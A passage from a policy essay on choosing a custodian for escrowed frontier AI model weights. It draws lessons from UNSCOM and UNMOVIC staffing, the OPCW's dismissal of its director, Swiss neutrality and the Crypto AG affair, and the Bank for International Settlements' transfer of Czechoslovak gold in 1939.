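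A more damaging report followed on 2 March. American technicians had installed equipment in 1996 to send pictures from UNSCOM's cameras to its Baghdad office. According to unnamed US officials, the technicians had also hidden antennas in it to intercept Iraqi military communications. Springer, in *UN Panel on Iraq Recommends 'Reinforced' Monitoring Regime*, writes that this differed from the operation Washington had admitted because UNSCOM reportedly knew nothing about it and it had no connection with banned weapons. Annan, Butler and Ekeus denied knowing of it, and the White House and State Department would not comment directly. Ritter also claimed that the CIA had placed its people among the inspectors from 1992, but he did not offer proof of everything he alleged.

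The United States certainly gained intelligence for itself through an operation that UNSCOM's leaders had approved and then lost control of. The claim about secret antennas is plausible, but the evidence for it is much weaker. The admitted facts were enough to do serious harm. The Arms Control Association's *UN Creates New Panel to Review Iraqi Disarmament* judged that the reports might have fatally undermined UNSCOM's credibility, and Butler announced in February that he would not seek another term.

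UNSCOM had already asked its inspectors to sign a contract never to reveal their findings to their governments. The contract gave little protection once the recordings went straight to the NSA, because the Americans no longer needed an inspector to break it. A weight custodian could make the same mistake if it let the depositor's country install and maintain the custodian's test machines or alarm system. The custodian's own engineers would have to be able to take the equipment apart and check it.

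### What UNMOVIC gained and lost

In March 1999 a United Nations panel under the Brazilian diplomat Celso Amorim recommended rebuilding the inspectorate with "a clear United Nations identity". That December the Security Council replaced UNSCOM with the UN Monitoring, Verification and Inspection Commission (UNMOVIC). The Arms Control Association's *UN Resolution 1284* records a vote of 11 to 0, with Russia, France, China and Malaysia abstaining.

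The new chairman, Hans Blix of Sweden, set out the staff rules in a plan that the United Nations (2000) published in April. Most staff would be UN employees under Article 100. UNMOVIC could use cost-free experts only in special circumstances, and Blix would have to approve each one personally. Outside specialists would join a roster, go through UNMOVIC's own training and work on UN contracts. Governments could still supply intelligence, but only to Blix and one office, and no information was to go back to them. Blix acknowledged in the plan that staff might need to talk to the providers to clarify a point or say what would interest them, though even a question can reveal what inspectors are looking for.

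UNMOVIC also had money that no single donor government could withhold. It received a small share of the revenue from Iraq's oil exports, according to its *Basic facts* (2002).

The change deprived UNMOVIC of experienced staff. By April 2000 about two thirds of UNSCOM's professional staff had left. The new rules were only partly to blame, since the inspectors had been out of Iraq for more than a year, but they did force those who remained on government contracts to compete for UN posts. Blix wanted some of them for their expertise. The Washington Institute, an American think tank, reported that he was resisting pressure from Council members who hoped to placate Iraq by keeping experienced specialists out. Governments can use a rule meant to keep out spies as an excuse to reject competent people.

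UNMOVIC eventually rebuilt its expertise. By its final report, it had a roster of 350 trained experts from more than 50 countries, according to UN News' *Iraq*. It had time to rebuild because Iraq did not let inspectors back in until November 2002. In February 2003, with the United States pressing for war, Blix told the Security Council that his inspectors had found no banned weapons apart from a small number of empty chemical munitions. That is good evidence of independence under pressure, though the invasion ended the inspections after less than four months.

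### Removing the person in charge

Article 100 forbids governments to give orders to the head of an organisation, but it does not stop the members from dismissing that person together. José Bustani, a Brazilian diplomat, was the first head of the OPCW, the chemical weapons agency in The Hague. In 2002, early in his second term, the United States accused him of mismanagement and demanded that he leave. Bustani thought the real reason was his effort to bring Iraq into the chemical weapons treaty, which would have sent OPCW inspectors there while the United States was considering war. On 22 April the members voted 48 to 7 to dismiss him, with 43 abstentions.

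Bustani took the case to the Administrative Tribunal of the International Labour Organization, which hears staff disputes for many international bodies. In July 2003 the tribunal ruled his dismissal unlawful, reasoning that officials would be exposed to political pressure if member states could remove them at will. It awarded him his lost pay and €50,000 in moral damages. By then his successor had been running the OPCW for about a year.

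The official who authorises releases should have a single fixed term, which removes the temptation to please governments before a reappointment. The agreement should list the grounds for dismissal and require a tribunal to hear the case before the dismissal takes effect, because a ruling fifteen months later would not help a state waiting for its model. Members would still need a quick way to suspend an official who was selling the weights. If the power to authorise releases passed automatically to a deputy they had already approved, they could suspend the official without also choosing who would decide the release.

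### Iran and the charge of leaking

In June 2025 Iranian officials and state media said that documents taken from Israel showed the IAEA had given Israel confidential information, including the names of nuclear scientists. The agency's Director General, Rafael Grossi, complained that Iran had obtained confidential agency documents. On 12 June the agency's board declared Iran in breach of its safeguards obligations, and Israel attacked the next day. Grossi rejected the claim that his report had caused the war. Iran suspended cooperation with the agency, whose inspectors left in early July.

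The dispute has continued. In June 2026 Grossi insisted that inspections were "going to happen" (South China Morning Post, *‘War of words’ won’t stop Iran nuclear inspections, says IAEA*, 2026). In August Iran's atomic energy chief, Mohammad Eslami, ruled out visits to bombed sites until the two sides agreed a protocol for wartime inspections (Press TV, *Iran blocks IAEA inspections of attacked nuclear sites until new protocol established*, 2026). In November he accused Grossi of passing information to Iran's enemies (Prensa Latina, *Iran accuses IAEA of sharing information with its adversaries*, 2026). Ten days later a foreign ministry spokesman complained that the agency's reports repeatedly reached Western media before their official release (Sputnik, *US & European Influence Destroys IAEA's Credibility*, 2026).

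These accusations come from a party to the conflict, were carried mainly by Iranian, Cuban and Russian state outlets, and do not establish that any IAEA employee leaked anything. The early appearance of reports is weak evidence against staff, because the agency sends reports to member states before publication and any delegation could pass one on. But Iran did not have to prove its case before it shut the inspectors out. A depositor that suspected a custodian's staff could also stop sending new versions of its model. The custodian's best defence would be a record that outside auditors could check, showing who had opened the deposit and when.

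### Finding people who can do the work

A weight custodian would find it harder than UNMOVIC did to hire its own specialists. The people who know how to load, test and repair a frontier model work mostly for a few companies, concentrated in the United States and China. Many own shares in their employer or may want to return to it. UNMOVIC trained a large roster of specialists, which suited chemical and missile expertise because it changes slowly. But an engineer who left an AI company three years ago may never have worked with the software that a new model needs.

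The custodian may therefore have to borrow some people, and the risk depends on who lends them. The depositor's engineers can already work with the model through their employer, so they have little reason to steal it. They are better placed to corrupt the deposit or report the custodian's plans to their government. Engineers from a rival or a beneficiary state are more likely to want a copy. Borrowed experts could help with test loads on the custodian's own machines, but they should never hold keys or take part in a release decision. Key-holders need no special knowledge of AI, so the custodian can apply UNMOVIC's hiring rules to them in full.

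Requiring two people to enter the vault together helps against disloyal individuals. Suppose twenty people are allowed in, and each has an independent 2% chance of secretly working for a government. The chance that at least one does is about 33%, and the chance that at least two do is about 6%. Those two would also have to serve the same government and be on duty together, which is unlikely if the custodian picks each pair at random. The calculation fails if a government has lent several of the twenty, because their loyalties are not independent.

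Mixing nationalities within each pair makes it harder for one government to control both people, but this only helps if the second person understands what the first is doing. If the March 1999 report was right, inspectors from many countries worked alongside the hidden antennas without noticing them. A Swiss security guard watching an American engineer type commands would be in the same position. The custodian needs at least a few technically skilled employees from different countries, even if borrowed experts do most of the testing.

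Long contracts can make staff less dependent on a future employer at home, particularly if they include a pension and bar staff from joining a depositor for some years afterwards. But people's skills would also become outdated. Long terms therefore suit key-holders and the official who authorises releases, while testers need shorter terms and refresher training before each new model arrives. UNMOVIC had almost three years to train its staff before inspections began, but a custodian that takes quarterly updates would have to test its first new version within months of opening.

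## State neutrality: Switzerland as custodian

A neutral state already employs vetted guards, technicians and officials, so a custodian run by such a state could avoid much new recruitment. Almost all its staff would be citizens of that state and answer to its government, so depositors and beneficiaries would have to judge that government rather than the loyalties of engineers from a dozen countries. Switzerland is the usual candidate, but its neutrality obliges it to do less than many people assume.

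### What neutrality requires

The law of neutrality applies to wars between states, and its main rules come from two of the Hague Conventions of 1907. A neutral state may not take part in the fighting, let either side move troops across its territory, or supply either side with weapons. In return, the warring states must leave its territory alone. The neutral state need not stop private companies from selling arms to the warring states, but Article 9 of the convention on land war requires it to apply any restriction on these sales equally to both sides.

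Neutrality policy covers whatever else a state does to convince others that it would stay out of a war, such as refusing to join a military alliance. No treaty fixes its content. Switzerland's seven-member government, the Federal Council, shares responsibility for it with parliament. According to the Council's *Neutrality Initiative*, the country can work with others on security and join sanctions while remaining neutral.

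A custodian needs to be impartial, which means applying the escrow agreement the same way whoever the depositor and beneficiary are. Most disputes over a release would arise in peacetime, when the Hague rules on trade with warring states do not apply. In June 2026 the United States was not at war with the Europeans whose access it cut off. If a Swiss vault had held a copy of Fable 5, Switzerland could have withheld it to please Washington without violating its neutrality, though it would have broken the escrow agreement.

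In wartime, neutrality might forbid even a rightful release. If a beneficiary at war loses access to a model its army wants, and the Swiss state hands over the weights, the enemy can argue that Switzerland has supplied war material. In 2022 Switzerland cited neutrality when it refused to let Germany pass Swiss-made ammunition on to Ukraine, although Germany already owned it. A private Swiss escrow agent would have more freedom under the Hague rules, but the government could still ban the export as long as it treated both sides alike.

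Neutral territory offers some physical protection. Stauffacher recounts that attackers struck large data centres in the Gulf in June 2026 on the grounds that the machines supported one side's military operations. The outages disrupted banking, transport and logistics in neighbouring countries that had no part in the conflict. An attack on a vault in neutral Switzerland would be unlawful and, for most attackers, hard to justify. Running the model for a warring army would make an attack easier to justify, so a Swiss custodian would be safer just storing the weights.

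Supporters of a Swiss vault can make a case that goes beyond the Hague rules. They can argue that Switzerland has no stake in disputes between AI powers, and that it profits so much from being trusted that it would not betray a depositor. They can add that it has stable courts, capable engineers and long experience as a host.

### Sanctions and the claim to have no stake

Switzerland has no frontier AI company to protect and belongs to neither NATO nor the European Union, so it has less reason than most rich countries to favour an American company over a French ministry, or the reverse. But it takes sides in some conflicts. On 28 February 2022, four days after Russia invaded Ukraine, Switzerland decided to adopt the EU's sanctions, and it has since followed most of them. The government considers this compatible with neutrality because the Hague rules concern military support.

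Russia put Switzerland on its list of unfriendly states, and in August 2022 it refused to let Switzerland represent Ukraine's interests in Moscow, saying that Switzerland had lost its neutral status. Neutral states traditionally represent hostile states in each other's capitals, as Switzerland has done for the United States in Iran since 1980. This works only if both sides accept the intermediary, and the same is true of escrow. Russia had an obvious motive to punish Switzerland for its recent sanctions, and its statement doesn't settle whether Switzerland is legally neutral, but its refusal was enough to block the arrangement.

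Sanctions could also block a release directly. Switzerland has frozen billions of francs' worth of Russian assets under sanctions it adopted from the EU. If it imposed sanctions on a beneficiary, Swiss law might forbid the custodian from handing over the weights. The escrow agreement would need a written exemption from future Swiss sanctions, but a government that had just imposed them would be under pressure to ignore the exemption.

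In 2026 Swiss voters had a chance to make the policy more predictable. The group Pro Suisse and members of the right-wing Swiss People's Party had launched a popular initiative to write "perpetual and armed" neutrality into the constitution. It would have banned cooperation with military alliances unless Switzerland was attacked or about to be. It would also have banned sanctions on warring states, except for UN sanctions and measures to stop others from evading sanctions. Opponents called it pro-Russian, according to New Vision's *Swiss reject plan to toughen neutrality* (2026).

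On 27 September, 70.1% of voters and every canton rejected the initiative, according to Le News' *Swiss voters decisively reject initiatives on neutrality and food security* (2026). The foreign minister, Ignazio Cassis, said the Swiss had not voted against neutrality itself. He said the result let the government keep deciding on sanctions case by case, according to Xinhua's *Swiss voters reject initiative to tighten constitutional neutrality* (2026).

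Deciding on sanctions case by case is reasonable for a foreign ministry, but it makes an escrow hard to plan. A Chinese company that deposited its weights in Switzerland could not know whether the Swiss would join European sanctions in a war over Taiwan. The initiative would have removed some of that doubt, but its ban on sanctions covered only states at war, so it would have done little about a cutoff in peacetime.

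A treaty about a single vault could bind Switzerland more tightly than the initiative would have. Swiss opponents could probably force a referendum on it by collecting 50,000 signatures, which would delay the vault. But a later government would find it harder to abandon a treaty that voters had approved.

### Crypto AG and the value of a reputation

Swiss banks, arbitrators and security companies benefit from the country's reputation for discretion. In theory, Switzerland would never betray even one depositor because it would lose too much business. The history of Crypto AG, a Swiss company that made cipher machines for governments, is the strongest challenge to that argument.

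*Fall Crypto AG* (2020) is a report by GPDel, the parliamentary committee that oversees Switzerland's intelligence services. It recounts that American intelligence used Crypto AG from the 1950s by agreement with the company's Swedish owner. The American services and German foreign intelligence jointly owned the company from 1970 until the German service left in 1993. Crypto AG exported machines with deliberately weak encryption, so its owners could read messages that the buyers thought were secure.

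Swiss foreign intelligence learned of this in the autumn of 1993. It collected technical details and customer lists so that it could break the encryption too, and did not warn the buyers. It later secured reliable access to this knowledge with the Americans' consent. The Swiss federal police investigated the company in 1994 and 1995 but had to close the case without finding out who owned it. The intelligence service did not tell the ministers in charge what it knew, and no defence minister heard of the operation until August 2019.

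GPDel concluded that the Swiss authorities shared responsibility for what the company did. It found the cooperation lawful but thought ministers should have been told. It also found that between 2011 and 2014 the intelligence service broke the rules by destroying records of its dealings with foreign partners.

Experts disagree on whether the affair violated Swiss neutrality. Swissinfo quotes Oliver Diggelmann, an international lawyer in Zurich, who considers it a clear violation because Switzerland acted as America's "sidekick" against potential enemies. Laurent Goetschel, a political scientist, thinks the question matters only if the authorities knew. The intelligence service knew from 1993, but its ministers did not. The Swiss Federal Council's reply to the committee, *Fall Crypto AG* (2021), denies any breach of the Hague rules. It argues that Article 9 concerns restrictions on warring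 states and that Switzerland had imposed none. That may be correct, but it addresses only one article and would not reassure a government whose messages the Swiss had read.

The Federal Council added that the affair had not damaged Swiss credibility, because hardly any other state had reacted to the news. This is weak evidence, since a government that has bought compromised machines has little reason to draw attention to the purchase. But if the Federal Council is right, the argument from reputation is weaker. An operation that Swiss intelligence had known about for 26 years became public and did the country little harm, so fear of exposure would probably not stop a Swiss agency from copying a deposited model.

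In 2020 GPDel noted that Swiss intelligence could still lawfully work with a foreign service and use a Swiss company to gather information about other countries. It asked the Federal Council to decide how much freedom the defence ministry should have to do so. The Federal Council agreed that political leaders must know about such operations in advance, but it did not rule them out. An escrow treaty would therefore have to forbid Swiss intelligence from using the vault, its staff or its suppliers.

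The treaty should also let outsiders inspect the vault. GPDel believes that Crypto AG never sold weak machines to the Swiss authorities, who could examine the equipment and influence its design. It concluded that the Swiss government could not responsibly buy encryption from foreign suppliers. A foreign government could object to a Swiss vault on the same grounds, so depositors and beneficiaries would need the right to take apart its locks, alarms and key-storage devices.

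The inquiry counts in Switzerland's favour, because few parliaments would have been so open about their own spies. The committee questioned 32 current and former officials, obtained the secret files and published a highly critical report within nine months of opening its investigation. But the intelligence service had kept the same committee uninformed since 1993, so parliamentary oversight would be a poor substitute for the beneficiary's own inspectors.

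### Courts, banks and tariffs

Stable courts can enforce an escrow contract and protect a custodian from arbitrary orders. But they may be too slow to help if a government delays the release of the weights by administrative means. Two companies that took over parts of Crypto AG faced this kind of administrative delay.

In December 2019, shortly before the scandal became public, the Swiss economics ministry suspended the companies' general export licences. They could still apply for permits for individual shipments, and in March 2020 Switzerland's export control group found no legal reason to refuse. In June the Federal Council nevertheless put off any decision until prosecutors had finished investigating the old company's exports. In August it turned down a request to reconsider.

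GPDel called the suspension unjustified and thought the open-ended delay had probably violated the duty of good faith. The Federal Council replied that it had seriously doubted the companies' internal controls and that nobody had a right to a general licence. Either way, a beneficiary that had just lost its model could not wait months while Swiss officials argued about a permit. When the custodian accepts the deposit, Switzerland should grant any export permission that Swiss law requires. American export law would remain a separate obstacle.

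A private Swiss custodian would also need a bank with access to dollars. In February 2026 the US Treasury proposed to bar American banks from holding accounts for MBaer, a small Swiss bank. Chavez recounts that MBaer was appealing against a Swiss order revoking its licence at the time. It withdrew the appeal the next day and went into liquidation, although the Treasury never finalized its proposal.

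The case shows that a right of appeal is of little use to a company that may run out of money before the hearing. The Swiss regulator already wanted to close this company, so the case doesn't prove that Washington can close any Swiss company it likes. A vault that the Swiss state paid for in francs would be safer from this kind of pressure, though the state has weaknesses of its own.

Other countries can use trade to put pressure on Switzerland. In August 2025 the United States imposed a 39% tariff on most Swiss goods, compared with 15% on goods from the European Union. President Trump's main complaint was the American trade deficit with Switzerland. In November, after Swiss business leaders had lobbied him in person, the two governments agreed to lower the rate to 15%. Switzerland promised to lower some of its own trade barriers, and Swiss companies were to invest $200 billion in the United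 States.

The tariff dispute had nothing to do with neutrality or custody, so it is only indirect evidence of how Switzerland would respond to pressure to keep a vault shut. But it gives an idea of the economic harm Switzerland could face, since for about three months its exporters faced a tariff more than twice as high as their European competitors did. If the United States threatened to restore that tariff to prevent a release, the Swiss government would have to weigh thousands of Swiss jobs against a promise to a foreign state. Switzerland's independence from alliances and blocs makes it attractive as a custodian, but also means that it would negotiate alone.

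A custodian that can complete a release within hours protects the host government as well as the beneficiary, because tariffs could not undo the release once it has happened. If the agreement gave Swiss ministers no power over the release, they could truthfully tell the US government that they had no decision left to make.

Switzerland also depends on American software. The federal administration decided to move its office systems to Microsoft's cloud. World Radio Switzerland's *Army worried about using Microsoft servers* reports that federal auditors criticised the security checks. Thomas Süssli, then chief of the armed forces, called the tools "unusable" because most military data is classified, and wanted a secure Swiss cloud instead. His objection suggests that the army would be a better guard for a vault than the civilian ministries, if the vault's machines stayed off the shared network.

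### Technical skill and experience as a host

Switzerland has engineers who can train and test language models. Its two federal technical universities, ETH Zurich and EPFL, developed Apertus, a model whose weights, training data and methods are all public. Stauffacher presents it as proof that a national investment can become infrastructure for other countries. The largest version released in 2025 has 70 billion parameters, one fortieth as many as Kimi K3. The people who built Apertus could probably learn to check a deposit of frontier model weights, but their experience is in publishing a model, which doesn't require the secrecy that escrow does.

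ITU's *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025) describes ICAIN, a Swiss initiative to pool computing power, data and skilled people from several countries for work in areas such as health and agriculture. One partner, AI Singapore, planned to use the Swiss model for languages and users in Southeast Asia. This makes Singapore a conceivable second host with some relevant expertise. But sharing research computers is very different from guarding another company's secrets, and Singapore imposed its own sanctions on Russia in 2022, so moving the vault there would not satisfy Moscow.

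Switzerland's experience hosting international institutions is a stronger argument. The UN's European headquarters and the Red Cross are in Geneva, and the Bank for International Settlements is in Basel. Swiss officials know how to write an agreement that keeps their own police and courts out of an institution's building. They also have decades of practice protecting institutions whose decisions annoy powerful governments.

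In all these cases, though, the institution makes the decisions and Switzerland hosts it. If a Swiss ministry held the keys and ruled on every release, Switzerland would have to defend each ruling as its own, and the country it ruled against could retaliate against Swiss exports. The evidence for Switzerland is therefore better as a host state than as a custodian.

### Microsoft's copy of its code

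The closest existing arrangement, Microsoft's backup copy of its code for European partners, uses Switzerland only as a location. Microsoft promised the copy in April 2025 and still used the future tense when it repeated the promise in February 2026 on a page for Swiss customers (Microsoft, 2026).

Microsoft has still not named an outside operator for the repository, and says it stores the code itself. If Microsoft also controls access, Swiss law offers much less protection than the location suggests, because a US order could forbid the company to open the repository. The partners' legal rights would be of little use without a copy of the code. The US government would find it harder to stop an independent Swiss holder with standing instructions to release the code.

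Microsoft and Delos Cloud, a subsidiary of the German software company SAP, formed a continuity partnership in November 2025. According to SAP's *Delos Cloud Forms Alliances with Bleu and Microsoft* (2025), the partnership is meant to keep services running if sanctions restrict Microsoft's cloud in Europe. Delos may then use the necessary Microsoft code to serve affected customers from a cloud under European control, according to Techzine's *SAP strengthens European digital resilience with cloud alliances*.

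The release condition is better than the one for the Swiss repository, which depends on a court order. In an overview of its commitments, Microsoft offers the fallback to European public bodies and highly regulated customers if a non-European government legally restricts Microsoft from serving a customer and Microsoft stops serving that customer as a result. An order like Lutnick's could therefore qualify. The condition would not cover sanctions imposed by the European Union or a case where Microsoft withdraws on its own initiative. Customers would also have to move their work to the new cloud, which could take longer than a short cutoff lasts.

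Neither company has explained whether Delos would get the code from Switzerland or already has it. The public statements also omit basic details, such as how often Microsoft updates the Swiss copy, who decides that the condition has occurred, and whether anyone has rebuilt a working service from the code. Microsoft lets qualified governments read its source code at supervised centres, including one in Ireland. If it published a fingerprint of the Swiss copy, those governments could check whether the code they read matched that copy.

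A depositor of model weights could adopt the Delos condition almost word for word, but should be more careful about the legal rights. Microsoft's partners receive permission from Microsoft, and a later American order might forbid the company to honour it. An agreement for weights should grant the beneficiary a permanent licence at deposit that takes effect on release without further action by the depositor.

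### Whom a Swiss vault would reassure

An American depositor would probably be comfortable with Switzerland. The Swiss state cooperated with American intelligence for years, follows most Western sanctions and has strong reasons to avoid another tariff dispute, so it is unlikely to give the weights to an enemy of the United States. For the same reasons, it might hesitate to release them to a European beneficiary against Washington's wishes. The beneficiary would still be better off than with an American custodian, and it could put some pressure of its own on the Swiss, who sell more to the EU than to the United States.

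Russia would almost certainly refuse a Swiss custodian, as either depositor or beneficiary. China is harder to predict. It sent negotiators to Geneva for trade talks with the United States in May 2025, so it still accepts Switzerland as a meeting place. But hosting talks requires less trust than holding weights, because talks last only a few days and neither delegation leaves its secrets behind. Governments that once bought machines from Crypto AG have the best reason to demand inspection rights before they accept any Swiss promise.

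Most of these objections concern Swiss control over the decision to release the weights or over the decryption key, and would matter less if Switzerland only stored an encrypted file. Swiss ministers could still stop the file from leaving the country, so the beneficiary might want another copy elsewhere.

The Swiss would also want something in return for the risk of retaliation. The agreement could make Switzerland one of the beneficiaries, with a right to use the model if its own access ended. Switzerland could then no longer claim to have no stake in the arrangement, but it would have its own reason to keep the deposit complete, up to date and ready to run.

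## Duty to the account holder: the Bank for International Settlements

The Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which Switzerland hosts but does not run, is a bank for central banks. It takes their deposits of currency and gold, makes payments on their orders and gives their governors a place to meet. The BIS's *Statement of account* (2026) lists assets of about 511 billion special drawing rights, the International Monetary Fund's accounting unit, on 30 June 2026. That is well over $600 billion. About sixty central banks own the BIS, including those of the United States, China and Russia. Private investors also held shares until 2001.

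Governments founded the BIS in 1930 to handle Germany's reparation payments after the First World War. In a convention that year and a 1936 protocol, they promised not to seize or restrict its assets, and few institutions have had such strong legal protection for so long.

The BIS has other advantages as a custodian. Its staff are technicians who check signatures, keep accounts and carry out orders, much as key-holders would. It earns its own income, so no member can cut off its funding. Its customers also have a reason not to interfere, because a government that forced open one account would make its own reserves there look less safe. However, a customer lost its gold in March 1939, in the most famous test of how the BIS treats customers in trouble.

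### Two orders from Prague

When German troops occupied Prague on 15 March 1939, the National Bank of Czechoslovakia had gold at the Bank of England. Some was in an account in the name of the BIS, which held it for the Czechoslovaks, and the rest was in the National Bank's own name.

*The Bank for International Settlements actually financed Hitler’s war machine* (2013) describes how German soldiers went straight to the Czechoslovak National Bank and forced its directors, under threat of death, to send two orders. One told the BIS to move 23.1 tonnes of gold from the Czechoslovak account in London to the account of the Reichsbank, Germany's central bank. The other told the Bank of England to move almost 27 tonnes from the National Bank's own account to the BIS.

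The BIS obeyed the first order. The Bank of England described what followed in an internal history that it wrote in 1950 and did not publish until 2013, according to City A.M.'s *The wartime story of the Old Lady and the Nazi gold*. On 21 March the BIS asked the Bank's chief cashier to move about £5.6 million of gold from its No. 2 account to its No. 17 account. The Bank was fairly sure that the No. 2 account belonged to the Czechoslovaks and believed, but was not certain, that the No. 17 account was the Reichsbank's. It moved the gold the same day. By the end of the month, about £4 million of the gold had gone from the No. 17 account to the Belgian and Dutch central banks, and the rest had gone on sale in London.

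The second order failed. Sir John Simon, the Chancellor of the Exchequer (Britain's finance minister), had told banks to block Czechoslovak assets, and Parliament was rushing to make the block law. Hansard (1939), the official record of Parliament, shows the measure in committee on 22 March, one day after the first transfer. Time's *Foreign News* explained that the government wanted to protect British creditors. It also recalled a recent precedent for the bankers: the Bank of England had handed over Austria's gold after the German takeover a year earlier.

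The block covered gold held in the National Bank's own name but not gold held in the BIS's name, because Britain had promised by treaty to leave BIS assets alone. Germany therefore obtained only the gold in the BIS's name. Immunity protects any decision a custodian makes, including a mistaken one.

By 22 March the governor of the Bank of France had telephoned Montagu Norman, who was governor of the Bank of England and a director of the BIS. He proposed that they jointly protest to the BIS's president, Johan Beyen, and ask him to move no more Czechoslovak assets before the next board meeting. Norman refused because he thought it wrong, and dangerous for the BIS, to influence the president's decisions for political reasons. On 24 March the French government asked the British government to stop the transfer, as Hansard records. The gold had already changed accounts, but some of it may still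 have been in London.

### What Parliament heard

According to Hansard, Simon told the House of Commons on 23 May that the Treasury had heard indirectly of the German attempt but had found no lawful way to stop it. He said he would have refused permission if it had been required.

Three days later Simon wrote to Norman to ask whether the Bank of England still held the gold. Norman replied only that the Bank held gold for the BIS from time to time and did not know whose it was. According to Hansard, Simon passed this assurance on to the Commons on 5 June, when the gold had been gone for two months. The assurance was misleading at best, since the Bank had been fairly sure whose gold it was, according to its own history. Norman could perhaps have argued that the BIS had never formally told the Bank who owned the account.

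Members also asked whose interests the British directors of the BIS served. One of the two, Otto Niemeyer, chaired its board. Simon replied that neither man represented Britain and that the government could not tell them what to do. The government thus deferred to the treaties, the Bank of England to its customer the BIS, and the BIS to its customer in Prague. None of the three accepted a duty to ask whether the Czechoslovak bankers had meant what they signed.

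The British government may have been more willing to allow the transfer than Simon admitted. *The First Cause of Stability of Our Currency is the Concentration Camp* (Roufos, 2024) cites an American telegram from early June 1939, which reported that the British had assured German negotiators in London that there would be no objection to the transfer. The telegram is second-hand and was written after the gold had left, so it is weak evidence of what ministers thought in March.

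### A valid signature and no politics

In May 1939, BIS officials said they had been obliged to carry out the transfer order because it bore the correct signature, according to *Czech Assets*, a newspaper report of the time. The BIS still says it honoured an order that was given, "as it later transpired, under duress".

The signature seems to have been genuine, but the word "later" understates what the BIS knew at the time. Its staff may not have known that soldiers had threatened to kill the directors, but they knew that the German army held Prague, and nobody could have thought the directors were free to refuse.

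The claim to have kept out of politics is weaker still, because giving a country's reserves to its occupier was a political act, and refusing would have been one too. Members of Parliament complained that the transfer in effect recognised a conquest that Britain had not recognised.

British policy changed as soon as the war began. In September 1939 the Treasury decided that it need not respect all the BIS's immunities in wartime. It told the Bank of England to refuse any BIS order that seemed likely to help the enemy, and to consult the Treasury before acting on the others. In October the government agreed to direct Norman and Niemeyer to protest against the transfer of more Czechoslovak gold, reportedly held in Amsterdam and Bern, if the French directors did the same. In June, Simon had said that the government had no authority to direct Norman and Niemeyer. Roufos reads a remark from that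 October, that war "overrides political considerations", as a British admission that politics had guided the earlier policy. The Bank's history attributes the remark to the French, so it isn't good evidence of a British admission, though the change of policy also suggests that politics had guided the earlier one.

Norman was cautious because he and Niemeyer wanted the BIS to survive the war so that it could help with postwar problems. It did survive, although the Bretton Woods conference of 1944 recommended abolishing it as soon as possible. Similarly, the managers of a weight custodian may come to care more about keeping the institution alive than about any one beneficiary, and may be tempted to give in to whoever could close it.

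### Obeying a customer or performing an agreement

In the debate of 26 May, recorded in Hansard, the Conservative member Gurney Braithwaite said that a banker's job is to look after depositors' money and produce it on demand, even when he knows that the customer wants it for something immoral. This is a sensible rule for a bank, because the money belongs to the customer and few people would want their bank to approve or reject their purchases. But the rule protects whoever controls the account, and in March 1939 that was the German army.

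An escrow custodian has a different duty because it has made promises to two parties. Neither the depositor nor the beneficiary can obtain the weights simply by requesting them. The custodian has to find out whether the release condition has occurred, and a signed letter from either party is only one piece of evidence.

If an American company put its weights in an ordinary BIS account in its own name and the US government ordered it to withdraw them, the company would sign a genuine instruction and the BIS would return the drive. The government would have removed the weights from the vault without a court case, a threat to the BIS or a breach of anyone's immunity, just when the beneficiary was about to need the model.

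The BIS would therefore need a contract under which the depositor could not recall the weights during an agreed term without the beneficiary's consent. The BIS has some experience in this role, having held collateral for bondholders after several countries restructured their debts. But it is known mainly for banking, and the contract would have to state clearly that its usual banking practices don't apply.

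### What would have stopped the transfer

Several members of Parliament thought the law already provided a remedy. George Strauss, a Labour member, argued that a bank may keep a deposit when it knows that a third party is forcing the customer to withdraw it. He also argued that the BIS held the gold in trust for the Czechoslovak people. Brendan Bracken, a Conservative, preferred delay. He said that with the right lawyer, the BIS could have spent two or three years corresponding about the true ownership of the gold. Harold Macmillan, a future prime minister, asked about the tribunal that the 1930 convention provided for disputes. Simon, speaking from memory, replied that there was no dispute for it to hear.

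A rule against obeying orders given under duress is difficult to apply, because people under duress can't easily report it. A rule based on publicly visible facts would be simpler. If a foreign army occupied a customer's capital, the bank would hold all orders from that customer until officials outside the army's reach confirmed them or a tribunal ruled. This rule would have stopped the transfer on 21 March, six days after the occupation.

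The hold would also need a sound way of deciding how it ends. The French proposal to wait for the next board meeting might only have delayed the loss, because the Reichsbank had a seat on the board and Norman opposed any interference. It would have been safer to let an independent tribunal decide and to keep the gold where it was until the tribunal ruled.

An ordinary bank that offers this protection risks losing customers. Simon warned that London would not remain the world's banking centre for long if its banks disobeyed their customers. Even a short delay can do harm. On 1 June 1939 the Bank of England delayed another BIS order, for gold that the Reichsbank had shipped to London, so that Simon could consult the government's lawyers. The BIS complained that payments were due the next day, and the Bank carried out the order without waiting for the lawyers, who later approved its decision.

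Suppose a bank receives 10,000 orders a year, one of them forced, and its checks wrongly delay 1% of the honest ones. The bank would delay about 100 honest orders to catch one forced order. Some of the delayed orders might come from central banks trying to pay for food during a war. An escrow custodian might receive one release request in ten years, so it can examine each one closely. But the request will probably come in an emergency, and a two-week hold would have lasted for most of the June 2026 cutoff.

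The custodian can avoid most of this delay by treating recalls and releases differently. It would refuse any recall that lacked the beneficiary's consent, so it wouldn't have to investigate whether a government had forced the depositor to recall the weights. It would put a release on hold only if a foreign army had occupied the beneficiary's capital or two rival governments claimed to represent the state. The agreement could name an official abroad, such as an ambassador, whose confirmation would lift the hold. However, the ambassador of a fallen government might no longer represent anyone at home and still obtain a frontier model.

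Section 25B of the US Federal Reserve Act settles disputes over who controls a foreign government's bank account by letting the Secretary of State certify who may give orders on it. The bank then doesn't have to judge whether a coup or an election was legitimate, but a single government makes that choice. The United States used this power over Afghanistan's reserves, part of which is now at the BIS.

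### The Afghan reserves

When the Afghan government collapsed in August 2021, American financial institutions held about $7 billion belonging to the country's central bank. SIGAR (2024), the American inspector general for Afghan reconstruction, reports that the United States froze the money and did not recognise the Taliban as a government. The State Department certified two Afghan economists, Anwar ul-Haq Ahady and Shah Mehrabi, to give orders on the accounts. They directed $3.5 billion to the Fund for the Afghan People, a foundation created in Geneva in September 2022, which keeps its money in an account at the BIS.

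The Fund's four trustees are the two economists, a US Treasury official and a Swiss diplomat. They may abstain, but every decision has to be unanimous, so any one of them can block a payment, and no event obliges them to make one. Their task is to protect the money and spend it "for the benefit of the Afghan people", and the long-term aim is to return what is left to the central bank.

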